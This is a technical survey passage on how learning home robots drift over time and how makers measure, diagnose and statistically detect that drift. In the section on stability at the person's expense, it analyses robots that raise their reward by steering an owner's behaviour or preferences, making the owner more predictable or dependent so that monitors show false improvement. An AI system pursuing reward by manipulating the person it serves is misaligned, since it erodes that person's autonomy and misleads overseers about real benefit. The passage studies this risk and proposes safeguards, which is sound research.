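At five handovers a day, the home robot would need more than four months to collect 680 interactions with its owner. It would collect 30 within a week, but learning from so few depends on training with simulated partners who resemble the owner. Parekh and Losey acknowledge that RILI may adapt more slowly to people who behave unlike those partners. In their simulations, RILI needed up to 1,000 interactions to adjust to a new kind of rule, which would take the home robot up to 200 days.

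### What muscle and brain control add

Research on devices that people control with signals from their muscles or brain follows the same users for longer. The learned part of such a device is a decoder, which turns these signals into movements of a cursor or an artificial hand. Users learn to produce clearer signals, and an algorithm may also adjust the decoder to those signals.

In *User adaptation in long-term, open-loop myoelectric training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) recorded muscle signals from eight able-bodied people and two amputees on 11 consecutive days. They trained a decoder on one day's signals and tested it on the next day's. The error fell, then levelled off after four days for the able-bodied participants and six to nine for the amputees. Nobody received feedback on their performance, so practice alone made the signals more consistent. The study therefore measured only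 the human side of co-adaptation, but it gives a rough idea of how long people can take to adapt.

*Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control* (Orsborn et al., 2014) shows that updating a machine need not prevent its user from learning. Monkeys moved a cursor with their brain activity, and the researchers adapted the decoder to improve its initial performance and to compensate when the recorded signals changed. The monkeys still became more skilled with practice and retained the skill.

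*The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis et al., 2018) describes two people with tetraplegia who trained for months for a brain-controlled race. Both their brain signals and their race performance showed signs of learning, and one of them won the gold medal. With two participants and no comparison group, the study cannot show how much the mutual training contributed.

These results make it more plausible that a person and a learning machine can reach a stable arrangement over days or weeks. They probably carry over best to devices that a person steers directly, such as a robot arm with a joystick. In decoder training, the on-screen target usually shows what the user was trying to do, which gives the algorithm a reliable error to correct. The home robot has no such target, so when its owner grabs a glass early, it has to guess whether the handover was too slow or the owner was thirsty. Unlike a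 decoder, a robot can also have a task and reward of its own, and it can then increase that reward by changing what the person does.

### Stability at the person's expense

Parekh and Losey measured such an effect in their game of tag. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it could more easily reach players who hid there. By the last 1,000 rounds, RILI was drawing players into the upper half significantly more often than LILI. This helped the robot catch them, even though they were trying to avoid it.

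This is harmless in a game of tag, but in a home the same kind of objective could reward a robot for making its owner easier to serve. Suppose an owner who varies their requests changes strategy in half of all sessions, and the robot earns an average task reward of 0.9. If the owner gives up and always asks for the same glass, the strategy changes stop, but the task reward falls to 0.7 because the robot is less useful. In the formula used by Wang and colleagues, with a penalty of 1 for each change and w = 0.5, the robot's total reward is 0.20 with the varied owner and 0.35 with the resigned one. The resigned owner yields the higher reward whenever w is above about 0.29.

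According to Wang and colleagues, stabilising a partner should not reduce the task reward in the long run if some stable strategy is at least as valuable as any other. They measure value by the robot's reward, so this condition protects the person only if that reward includes everything the person cares about.

A robot may change what a person wants as well as what they do. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which a person's reward function can shift to match the robot's as they watch its actions and the outcomes. A robot that plans with this model may deliberately fail in order to teach the person something. In the paper's example, the person learns the best response to the robot's actions, which looks more like gaining information than acquiring a new desire, although the mathematics does not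 distinguish between the two.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues write a robot's influence on a person's preferences, θ, as

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which is the probability of moving to state s′ and preferences θ′ after action a. Besides the preferences the person started with and those they ended up with, the robot's score can use the ones they held at each moment.

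Suppose the owner likes to fetch their own book in the evening. If the robot waits to be asked, each evening is worth 0.6 to them and their preferences stay the same. If it always brings the book unasked, an evening is worth only 0.4. After four weeks, however, they have come to prefer being served, and the evening is worth 0.9. The totals over 56 evenings are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Robot waits | Robot brings the book |
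|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.6 | 22.4 |
| At each moment | 33.6 | 36.4 |
| At the end | 33.6 | 50.4 |

A robot trained to maximise its owner's nightly ratings over the eight weeks would bring the book. The ratings would then rise from 0.4 to 0.9 and stay there. A monitor would show an improvement followed by excellent stability, although the owner in week one would not have considered the change an improvement.

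One reply to this objection is that influence is often welcome and also unavoidable, since any robot that behaves consistently teaches people what to expect. The influence can wear off, as it did in the driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, although people may have less reason to resist a robot designed to help them.

Another reply is that a robot can guide people and still respect a refusal. In the table-carrying study, the robot yielded to people who insisted on their own plan. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to a robot arm that people steered with a joystick. This arm performed better than one that only assisted with the user's preferred goal, and people reported comparable trust in both.

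Trust ratings are a weak safeguard, though. In the repeated table-carrying trials, people were most likely to follow the robot if they trusted it more and were less confident in their own ability at the start. If the same holds in care, the people whose behaviour changes most could be those least able to object. *Responsible Personalisation* lists manipulation and the erosion of autonomy among the risks of personalised robots, and cites a longer-term study in which participants tended to trust a robot more in later sessions. It also reports mixed evidence on whether people trust a physical robot more than a virtual one, so having a body does not necessarily make a robot more influential.

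One technical response is to shorten the robot's planning horizon. If the robot in the example looked only one week ahead, bringing the book would earn 2.8 and waiting would earn 4.2, so it would wait. Xie and colleagues' version without influence works on the same principle. Carroll and colleagues argue that a shorter horizon helps only partly. It removes the robot's incentive to change its owner's preferences, but the robot can still change them by accident. The robot may also fail to do things the owner would later appreciate, such as encouraging them to keep exercising an injured shoulder. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a robot should aim for when preferences can change, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

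No formula determines which changes in the owner are acceptable, so the maker and the owner have to agree on them in advance. Learning where to hold a hand to make handovers easier is probably acceptable. Asking for less, walking less or no longer objecting should count as possible harm, even if the success rate rises. The robot should never receive a reward simply because its owner has become more predictable.

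## What to measure, and how to tell the causes of drift apart

To find out why performance has changed, the maker has to record more than the success rate, then run tests that each rule out some of the possible causes.

### Outcomes, takeovers and time

An episode's outcome is easy to log and available as soon as the episode ends, but a single success or failure carries little information. With 35 episodes a week and a true success rate of 90%, the measured weekly rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a fall to 85% could go unnoticed for weeks.

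Outcomes can also hide a person's help, as with the lenient success rule described earlier. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised robots learning three real tasks and took over when a policy failed. The operator and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, and at least 90% in every round, although the policies had low success rates at first.

Logging takeovers makes this help visible. *I3L* (2026) gives formulas for their number K, the share of frames under human control F, and their duration D:

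K = h₀ + Σₜ (1 − hₜ₋₁)hₜ, F = (1/M) Σₜ hₜ and D = (1/f) Σₜ hₜ.

Here hₜ is 1 if the person is in control in frame t and 0 otherwise, M is the number of annotated frames, and f is the number of frames per second. If the home robot's owner holds its arm twice during a 30-second handover, for three seconds each time, K is 2, F is 20% and D is six seconds. A single six-second hold gives the same F and D, but K is 1. With a remote control, a computer can record h automatically. In a home, someone has to find the takeovers on video, or a program has to infer them from the force on the arm.

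People also differ in when they step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to intervene when its progress stalled. According to the researchers' reference values, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. More takeovers could therefore mean that the robot is worse or that its owner is less patient.

If the robot decides when to ask for help, as in Sirius-Fleet, the intervention rate also depends on the robot's settings. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the detector's specification alongside the rate. *ARMADA* (2025) reduced its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three evaluation rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. In the first round, however, ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius because of how it rewinds the robot. The trend in one system's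 intervention rate is therefore more informative than a comparison of rates between two systems.

Durations give more information per episode than a yes or no, and the robot's clock can record them with almost no extra effort. *Habilis-β* (2026) has a robot repeat a fixed task cycle, typically for an hour, and measures how much work it completes per unit of time and how long it runs without an intervention. In a home, total time doesn't show whether the robot or the owner was slow, so the log should separate the time until the robot holds out the glass from the time until the owner takes it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend also logging missed dockings, network drops, clock errors and the time needed to recover from failures. If the clocks of two sensors drift a second apart, every handover may appear to take a second longer.

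### The policy's actions and internal features

The maker can measure behaviour drift with Dₖ, the distance between two versions' actions in the same stored situations. This takes storage and computing time but no effort from the owner, and the maker can do it before releasing an update. Dₖ does not detect changes in how the arm carries out a command.

A policy's internal features are the numbers its network computes between input and output. If this week's images produce features unlike those of the reference period, the surroundings or the camera have probably changed. The comparison needs no labels and can reveal a change before the robot fails. But many such changes are harmless, such as the new backgrounds that barely affected OpenVLA-OFT. Training can also change what a feature stands for, so features from two versions of a policy are hard to compare. Computing the features with a separate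 network that never changes avoids this problem. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) used a fixed, pre-trained network to compare sets of photographs.

### What the person does and reports

Some measures of a person's behaviour are easy to collect. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) counted the hours in which a family actively interacted with its robot at least once, excluding the robot's own reminders. This measure intrudes very little, but it does not show how long an interaction lasted or how well it went.

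Speech data can also be useful. *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy* (2026) followed eight people who used a dementia therapy robot at home. The four who completed at most three sessions had taken longer to start speaking in their first session than the other four, but eight people are too few for a firm conclusion. Such logs also contain no later data from people who stop using the robot, so averages for later sessions describe only those who continued.

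Measuring engagement in detail takes much more work. In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators marked each video frame to show whether an autistic child was engaged with a robot. The month-long study produced about three hours of recordings for each of seven children. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

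Even with good labels, the trend can depend on the analysis. Jain and colleagues report that engagement fell significantly for every child (p < 0.01). *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children* (2019) found no trend in engagement (p = 0.99) in what appears to be the same deployment, with seven children who were engaged 65% of the time. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues divided each child's data into tenths, while the earlier paper described engagement across sessions. The maker should therefore choose the unit of analysis before looking at the results.

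Questionnaires can measure the outcomes a robot is meant to improve, but the answers arrive weeks apart. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used standardised measures at the start, middle and end of an eight-week trial with 40 autistic children who already knew a commercial robot. Some families kept the robot and others gave it up. The children who kept it became less anxious, but those who gave it up improved more in social motivation, understanding emotions and empathy. A log of happy sessions with the robot would not have shown this difference. The researchers had no usage logs, however, so they could not tell whether time with the robot had replaced time with people.

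### Comparing movements with the Hellinger distance

Many of these measurements are trajectories, meaning sequences of positions, speeds or other readings over an episode. No two are identical, so a detector has to compare a recent set with a reference set. If f and g are the probability densities of a reading in the two sets, the squared Hellinger distance between them is

H² = ½ ∫ (√f(x) − √g(x))² dx.

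It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it becomes

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Suppose the home robot used to approach its owner at a mean speed of 0.20 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.02. H² is about 0.25 if the mean falls to 0.17, and about 0.11 if the mean stays the same but the standard deviation doubles.

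Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues (2020), in *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots*, combine this distance with a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats a run as a series of unobserved phases, each with its own distribution of sensor readings and its own probabilities of leading to the other phases. To check a robot as it moves, the method finds the most common phase in the last few readings and measures how far those readings are from what the model expects. To compare whole runs, it fits a second model to the new run, pairs up the phases and computes

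D = Σᵢ wᵢ · ½[H²(bᵢ, bᵢ′) + H(aᵢ, aᵢ′)],

where wᵢ is the long-run share of time in phase i, bᵢ is its distribution of readings, and aᵢ holds its transition probabilities. The primes mark the new run.

A test of this used a small robotic boat that repeated one route on Lake Garda. Compared with day one, the distance was 0.011 on day two and 0.242 on day 11, a day an expert had labelled abnormal. One phase accounted for 87% of the day 11 distance, because the boat travelled down the lake more slowly and did not keep a straight line.

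They also tested it on a robot that looked for an older resident in three rooms of a test home. The robot made 149 runs in nine days to simulate a month of use. The method gave high distances to all four runs that an expert had labelled anomalous and low distances to the rest. In one of the four, the robot moved too fast, and in another it got stuck near furniture. In the other two, it found the person in an unexpected place, so those detections did not indicate a fault in the robot. All four were isolated runs, and the experiments did not test whether the method detects lasting changes in a learned policy.

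Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli (2022), in *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0*, split the distance into a contribution from each sensor. When a mobile robot in their laboratory left its usual route and headed for a window, the contributions from the left and central lasers rose first, then the right laser's, and later the contribution from the robot's position. The operators concluded that someone had probably left a curtain open and the lasers were measuring distances through the glass. This is only one run, but it shows how the order of changes can point to a cause.

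### Edit distances

A trajectory can also be written as a string of symbols, one for each place or stage. The Levenshtein distance L is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Suppose the home robot normally approaches, extends its arm, waits, releases the glass and retreats. If it now pulls its arm back and extends it again before waiting, the string grows from five symbols to seven and L is 2. The Levenshtein ratio takes length into account:

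(|a| + |b| − L) / (|a| + |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. Here it is 10/12, or 0.83, and identical strings score 1. Related measures also allow neighbouring symbols to swap places, or stretch one sequence in time to fit the other.

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, tested ten such measures in a simulated maze. The researchers kept the program's policy fixed and changed the probabilities of where each move would lead. They measured how far the paths from before and after the change were from the best path, and used Welch's t-test to check whether the average distances differed. The Levenshtein ratio and two other measures detected all eight changes, while the weakest measure detected five. None raised a false alarm in ten tests without a change, but ten tests are too few to rule out a false-alarm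 rate of up to about 26% for any one measure.

The distances did not grow steadily with the size of the change. With one fixed policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 before any change, 2.19 after a moderate one and 3.05 after a larger one. These measures can therefore show that something has changed, but not how much.

The researchers also simulated a cart balancing a pole and raised gravity in seven steps. The ratio detected five of these steps and the plain distance detected three. But they trained a new policy at each step, so the paths could have differed because of the policy, the gravity or both. All of this was done in simulation, without people.

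### Matching on context

Like the comparison in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, both kinds of distance can indicate a change in behaviour when only the robot's situations have changed. Suppose the home robot approaches from the left 90% of the time in the living room but only 20% of the time in the kitchen, where a counter is in the way. In the reference period, 80% of requests come from the living room, so 76% of all approaches are from the left. Then the owner starts going out on weekday mornings and cooking when they get home, so 70% of requests come from the kitchen and the share of approaches from the left falls to 41%. This looks like a large behaviour drift, but within each room the robot approaches from the left as often as it did before.

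The simplest remedy is to compare kitchen data only with kitchen data, and living room data only with living room data. Cobb and Van Looveren extend this to contexts that vary continuously, such as the time of day. Their method samples recent contexts, compares recent and reference data from contexts similar to each, and averages the differences. To judge whether the average is unusually large, it repeatedly reassigns the labels "recent" and "reference" at random, while preserving their relationship with the context, and recomputes the average.

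In simulations, even a slightly narrower range of contexts made ordinary tests badly miscalibrated, while the new method produced about as many false alarms as intended. In an experiment with six categories of photographs, the new method was also better than an ordinary test at detecting a change confined to one or two categories. None of these experiments involved robots.

Matching has limits in a home. A request from the garden has no match if nobody made one there during the reference period. Dividing a week's 35 episodes by room and time of day can leave only a few in each group. The maker should also not match on things the robot may have changed. If the owner now holds out a hand lower because the robot arrives lower, comparing only episodes with the same hand height would hide the drift.

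### When the measure itself drifts

A proxy measure can change its meaning even if the robot and the person behave as before. In the museum study in *Learning on the Job*, the robot estimated visitors' engagement from its head camera and used the estimate as its reward. *Are you still with me?* (2020) introduced the estimator and validated it on recordings from a different robot with different people. The estimator scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

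After the museum reopened following the COVID lockdown, the robot learned new tours for eight weeks. Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour, but estimated engagement fell. The researchers suspect face masks made engagement harder to detect.

Another possible explanation is that the new tours may have kept less interested visitors who would previously have walked away, which would lower the average even if the estimator worked perfectly. The estimate was also lower during the new tours than in the two weeks afterwards, when the robot gave its old tours again. That fits this explanation better, unless fewer visitors wore masks by then. The team also replaced a depth camera at some point in the deployment. To separate these explanations, someone would have to label video from each period by hand.

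Jain and colleagues show how much an estimator's performance can depend on when its training data were recorded. A model trained on random samples from all the children's data detected 82% of the moments when a child was disengaged, while a model trained only on the early part of a child's own data detected 45% of that child's later moments of disengagement. The lower figure is more realistic because a deployed robot can train only on past data.

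Such errors can create a false trend. Let d be the true share of time a person is disengaged, t the share of that time the estimator catches, and u the share of engaged time it wrongly flags. The measured share is

m = td + u(1 − d).

Suppose d stays at 30% and u at 10%, while t falls from 80% to 50%. Then m falls from 31% to 22%, and the robot appears to have become more engaging. The maker can correct for this by labelling a new sample by hand to estimate the current t and u, then calculating the true share as d = (m − u)/(t − u), which gives 30% both times. This takes a fair amount of labelling, because even with 200 labelled clips, only about 60 would show disengagement, and the standard error of t would be about six percentage points.

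### Four tests that separate the causes

A probe task is one the robot repeats in the same way at intervals, with no person taking part. Every week, the home robot could lift a marked glass at its charging dock and put it on a stand 20 times, under a fixed lamp. Zhou and colleagues' repeated tests after two months were probe tasks of this kind. Running a second probe beside the owner's chair while the owner is out shows whether the room makes a difference. A policy that is still being updated should not train on the probe episodes, because it may then get better only at the probe.

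Replaying stored observations through the old and current versions, as in the calculation of Dₖ, isolates the policy. If a frozen policy gives different results, something in the surrounding software has changed. Replay can show that two versions differ, but not which works better, because the recorded scene cannot respond to the new action.

Restoring the old version for a few days can show whether a difference matters in practice. In the museum, the number of exhibits per tour fell back to its earlier level when the old tours returned, which is good evidence that the learned policy had caused the rise. The test is harder to interpret when a robot has only one owner, because that person may already have adapted to the new version.

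The last test is to recheck the sensors and the labels. An engineer can compare the joint readings with a measured position, point the camera at a printed target, and watch a sample of episodes to see whether the log is correct.

The table shows the typical results if there is only one cause.

| Cause | Probe at dock | Probe by chair | Replay | Old version restored | Sensors and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
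| Robot | Worse | Worse | Same actions | No recovery | May show an offset |
| Surroundings | Normal | Worse | Same actions | No recovery | Normal |
| Person | Normal | Normal | Same actions | No recovery | Normal |
| Policy | Often worse | Often worse | Different actions | Recovery | Normal |
| Measure | Normal | Normal | Same actions | No recovery | Log disagrees with the recheck |

### The home robot in week eight

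Suppose the home robot's success rate has fallen from 90% to 70% (49 of 70 episodes in weeks seven and eight). The maker released an update at the start of week seven, about when the owner's new weekday routine began.

The maker first matches on context, since this needs nothing from the owner. In the reference period, the robot succeeded 94% of the time in the living room and 74% in the kitchen. With 70% of requests now coming from the kitchen, the expected success rate is 80%. The change in routine therefore explains about half of the decline. The remaining ten points are about two standard errors, so they justify further tests but could still be due to chance.

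Replay comes next because the owner doesn't notice it either. The old and new versions choose almost the same actions in the stored situations, so the update is probably not responsible. The maker can therefore skip restoring the old version, a step that might have forced the owner to adjust twice.

The robot then runs the probe at its dock for three nights. It lifts the glass in 47 of 60 attempts, compared with 58 of 60 in the reference period, and its success rate beside the chair is about as low. According to the table, this suggests that the cause is in the robot. The joint readings and the camera are correct, so the engineer checks the gripper and finds worn pads. With new pads, the robot again lifts the glass in 58 of 60 attempts.

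Success with the owner then rises to only about 80%, because the kitchen is still the harder place to work. An engineer who expected it to return to 90% might keep looking for a fault that no longer exists.

If both probes had been normal, the maker would have had to consider the owner and the log as possible causes. A program that counts takeovers from video might mistake the loose sleeve of a winter cardigan for a hand on the robot's arm. Watching 20 of the recorded takeovers would probably show whether this had happened.

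### What a household allows the maker to log

Continuous video would make many of these tests easier, but few people would want it in their home. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) notes that long deployments need systems that respect privacy, keep data across sessions and work with little supervision. *Beyond Companionship* (2025), which draws on interviews about robotic pets for older adults, recommends giving the person in the home immediate and detailed control over access, including which rooms are off limits.

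If the owner switches off the camera whenever they feel unwell, the log will contain mostly good days and may make life with the robot look more stable than it is. With the owner's agreement, the robot can record when logging was off, but nothing else about those periods.

The maker can also choose measurements that reveal less about the owner. Probe episodes contain no people, so the maker can keep video of them for later replay. The robot can compute Hellinger or edit distances itself and send only the results. Even a list of request times is sensitive, though, because it shows when the owner is usually out.

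Labels are harder to replace, because somebody has to watch video of a person at home. The home robot's 35 weekly episodes, at 30 seconds each, come to less than 18 minutes of video, but marking every frame would take much longer. Judging 20 random clips a week for success and takeovers is more realistic. The owner could judge them to keep the video in the house, although their standards may change as well. Mixing a few old clips in with the new ones would reveal such a change. If the owner called a handover a success in week two and calls the same clip a failure in week eight, part of the measured decline may come from the labels.

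## Statistical tests that detect a change across episodes

Even with correct labels and matched contexts, the home robot may have a bad week by chance. If it drops three glasses instead of one, its maker has to decide whether to send an engineer. A statistical test replaces that judgement with a rule, so the maker can work out in advance how often it will send an engineer when nothing is wrong, and how long a real fault will last before it sends one.

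### False alarms and detection delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) measures false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of observations until an alarm if no change ever happens. The detection delay is the number of episodes between a change and the alarm it causes. A more sensitive detection rule shortens both the average run length and the delay, so evaluating a rule requires both numbers.

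A test with an average run length of 1,000 episodes, or 200 days at five a day, can raise a false alarm much sooner. If the risk is about the same every day, the chance of a false alarm within the first eight weeks is 24%.

Most familiar tests control false alarms only for a single look at the data. If an engineer runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each day's new data for eight weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁶, or 94%. Rerunning the test on all the data so far also inflates the rate, though by less, because the looks share data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a coin that came up heads 60% of the time. They used a standard lower bound on the probability of heads that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong about that often when they looked once, but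 when they recomputed it as new flips arrived, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%.

A crude remedy is to divide the allowance for false alarms among the daily tests, which here means testing at 0.09% a day. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking, so a real change would take longer to detect.

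### CUSUM, one episode at a time

The best-known test designed for repeated checking is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score S that starts at zero. After each episode with outcome xₙ, the rule is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ)]).

Here p₀ is the probability of the outcome in the reference period, and p₁ is its probability after the change the maker wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold.

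Suppose the maker wants to detect a fall in the home robot's success rate from 90% to 80%. A failure is twice as likely after the change, so each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 to the score. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. If the first episode succeeds, the score stays at zero. Two failures raise it to 1.386, and five successes bring it down to 0.797. About six successes cancel one failure, so the score tends to climb only if more than 14.5% of episodes fail.

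The score never goes below zero, so that months of good performance don't delay detection of a later decline. Without the reset, the score would be about −37 after 1,000 ordinary episodes. If the success rate then fell to 80%, the score would take more than 800 episodes to return to zero.

Shin and colleagues prove that a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 episodes between false alarms. Ten failures in a row would reach it. After the change, the score rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044, per episode. At that rate it takes roughly 156 episodes to reach 6.9, about a month at five a day. The maker can do little to shorten this delay using outcomes alone. If the maker knows both success rates and the episodes are independent, no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

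However, Shin and colleagues warn that this threshold can be very conservative for CUSUM. The table gives the average number of episodes until an alarm for two thresholds, using a standard approximation for independent outcomes. The approximation accounts for the resets, so the delay at 80% is slightly shorter than 156 episodes.

| Actual success rate | Threshold 6.9 | Threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
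| 90% | 34,000 | 1,000 |
| 87% | 1,600 | 270 |
| 85% | 500 | 150 |
| 80% | 140 | 60 |
| 60% | 33 | 17 |

If the true success rate is 90%, the higher threshold gives one false alarm in about 19 years, and the maker could use the lower one to detect the fall in 12 days. But the maker estimated that rate from 140 episodes, 126 of them successful, so it has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the true rate was 87% all along, the lower threshold would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks. A longer reference period would therefore improve this detector more than a better formula would.

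### A hundred robots

False alarms add up across a fleet. If a hundred home robots together complete 500 episodes a day, and false alarms are 1,000 episodes apart on average, the maker would receive one about every two days. The guarantee for the threshold of 6.9 allows this rate, although, judging by the table, the maker would receive one about every two months under ideal conditions.

To guarantee an average of 1,000 days between false alarms across the fleet, the maker needs each robot to average 500,000 episodes between false alarms. The threshold then rises to ln 500,000, or 13.1, and the delay in detecting a robot that has fallen to 80% grows from about one month to two. The maker can avoid the longer delay by keeping the lower threshold and having each alarm start a night of probe tasks instead of an engineer's visit.

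### Using the rewards within an episode

A yes-or-no outcome discards almost everything that happened in an episode. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) uses the reward at every step instead. These rewards are difficult to test because they are correlated within an episode and some steps are much noisier than others. If the rewards are simply added up, the noisiest steps dominate the total.

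Their test weights each step. Let X be the list of rewards, μ its mean in the reference data, and Σ its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every step and the covariance of every pair of steps. The statistic is

s = W·X, with W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹,

where 1 is a list of ones. The alarm goes off when s is unusually low. If the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is simply one divided by the step's variance.

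Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. If each reward is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the weights are 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum then falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1.005, so the fall is about 1 standard deviation. Detecting the fault equally clearly with the plain sum would take about 25 times as many episodes.

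Greenberg and Mannor prove that this weighting is the best possible if the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the fault lowers the reward at every step by the same amount. Without assuming a normal distribution, the weighting is still at least as good as the plain mean when the test covers many episodes. For faults that affect only some steps, they propose a partial test that multiplies the deviations X − μ by Σ⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest results (the lowest 90% in the experiments).

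Resampling the reference data gives the alarm threshold. A computer draws whole episodes at random, strings them together into an artificial deployment, runs all the planned tests on it, and records the most extreme result. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial deployments raise an alarm. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one. Because the threshold is based on the most extreme result from each deployment, it also accounts for repeated testing, including tests in the middle of an episode.

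The experiments used three standard simulated tasks. In Pendulum, a program keeps a pole upright. In HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional cheetah runs as fast as it can, and in Humanoid, a figure walks without falling. The reference data ranged from 3,000 to 10,000 episodes. The researchers then changed the simulated world, for example by increasing the penalty for control effort, and ran each scenario 100 times.

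The tests were set to allow a 5% chance of a false alarm per 30 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid and per 50 in HalfCheetah, and the measured rates were close to that. The new tests detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, a test on the plain mean missed the change even when the control cost had tripled. In HalfCheetah, the standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the later steps added mostly noise.

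The weighted test failed when the researchers lengthened the pendulum's pole. Rewards fell at many steps but rose slightly at a few steps with very large weights, which dominated the sum. The variances in Pendulum differed by up to five orders of magnitude, so even the partial test could not compensate. A combination that ran the plain mean, the partial test and Hotelling's test (a standard test for a change in several averages) in parallel handled every scenario reasonably well. The maker of a home robot should probably use such a combination, since nobody knows beforehand which steps a fault will affect.

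The home robot would need to record a number at each step, such as the distance between the glass and the owner's hand. Greenberg and Mannor found that 300 reference episodes gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. At five episodes a day, the robot would take two months to collect that many. At their false-alarm rate of 5% per 30 episodes, each robot would also raise about three false alarms a year.

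### When one person's episodes are not independent

The method assumes that episodes are independent, that they all come from the same distribution until the change, and that the policy is fixed. Resetting a simulated pendulum before each episode satisfies these assumptions, but repeated interaction with a person does not, because the person's memory of one episode, such as a dropped glass, can affect the next.

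If a tired owner makes every episode worse on some days, outcomes from the same day are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 and five episodes a day, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be if episodes were independent. A test designed to give a false alarm in 5% of checks then gives one in about 11%. Resampling single episodes would not reveal this, because it scatters a bad day's episodes across the artificial deployment.

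A trend during the reference period causes a different error. Suppose the success rate rises from 84% to 96% over the four reference weeks as the owner becomes more skilled, for an average of 90%. If worn pads later lower the rate from 96% to 90%, a comparison with that average does not detect the decline. If the owner's enthusiasm affects the first month's results more than skill does, the test raises a false alarm when the novelty wears off.

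Resampling larger blocks, such as whole days or weeks, is one way to handle correlation. Four reference weeks from one owner contain only four weekly blocks, but a maker with 100 robots can resample whole households. The threshold then reflects how much ordinary deployments differ between people, including how they learn. Greenberg and Mannor suggest a similar extension in an appendix, noting that even a system that never resets could use their method if reference data from other instances exist. Resampling households makes the test less sensitive for an owner who is steadier than most.

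Another remedy is to remove the trend and test what remains. However, a line fitted to all eight weeks would also remove a steady decline of two points a week. Fitting the line only to the reference weeks avoids this, but a line that climbs from 84% to 96% over those weeks predicts a success rate above 100% by week six.

It makes more sense to model the owner's expected learning as levelling off. Let fₖ be the failure rate the maker expects in session k, perhaps based on data from other households, and gₖ the rate that would be worrying. In CUSUM, a failure then adds ln(gₖ/fₖ) and a success adds ln[(1 − gₖ)/(1 − fₖ)]. If the maker expects 20% failures in the first week and would worry about 40%, a failure adds 0.693 and a success subtracts 0.288. The same formula works with separate expected rates for daylight and darkness. However, an owner who learns slowly looks like a robot that is getting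 worse, so the maker still needs probe tasks to distinguish the two.

Each release of an updated policy violates the last assumption, because new parameters change both the average rewards and the covariances that determine the weights. If the maker releases a version every month and needs 300 reference episodes from the home for each one, the reference will never be ready in time. Test robots could supply reference episodes sooner, but those episodes would not include the owner.

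### Adaptive windows and kernel tests

CUSUM needs a reference rate and a size of change in advance. ADWIN, an algorithm that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

√(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it reports a change and drops the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

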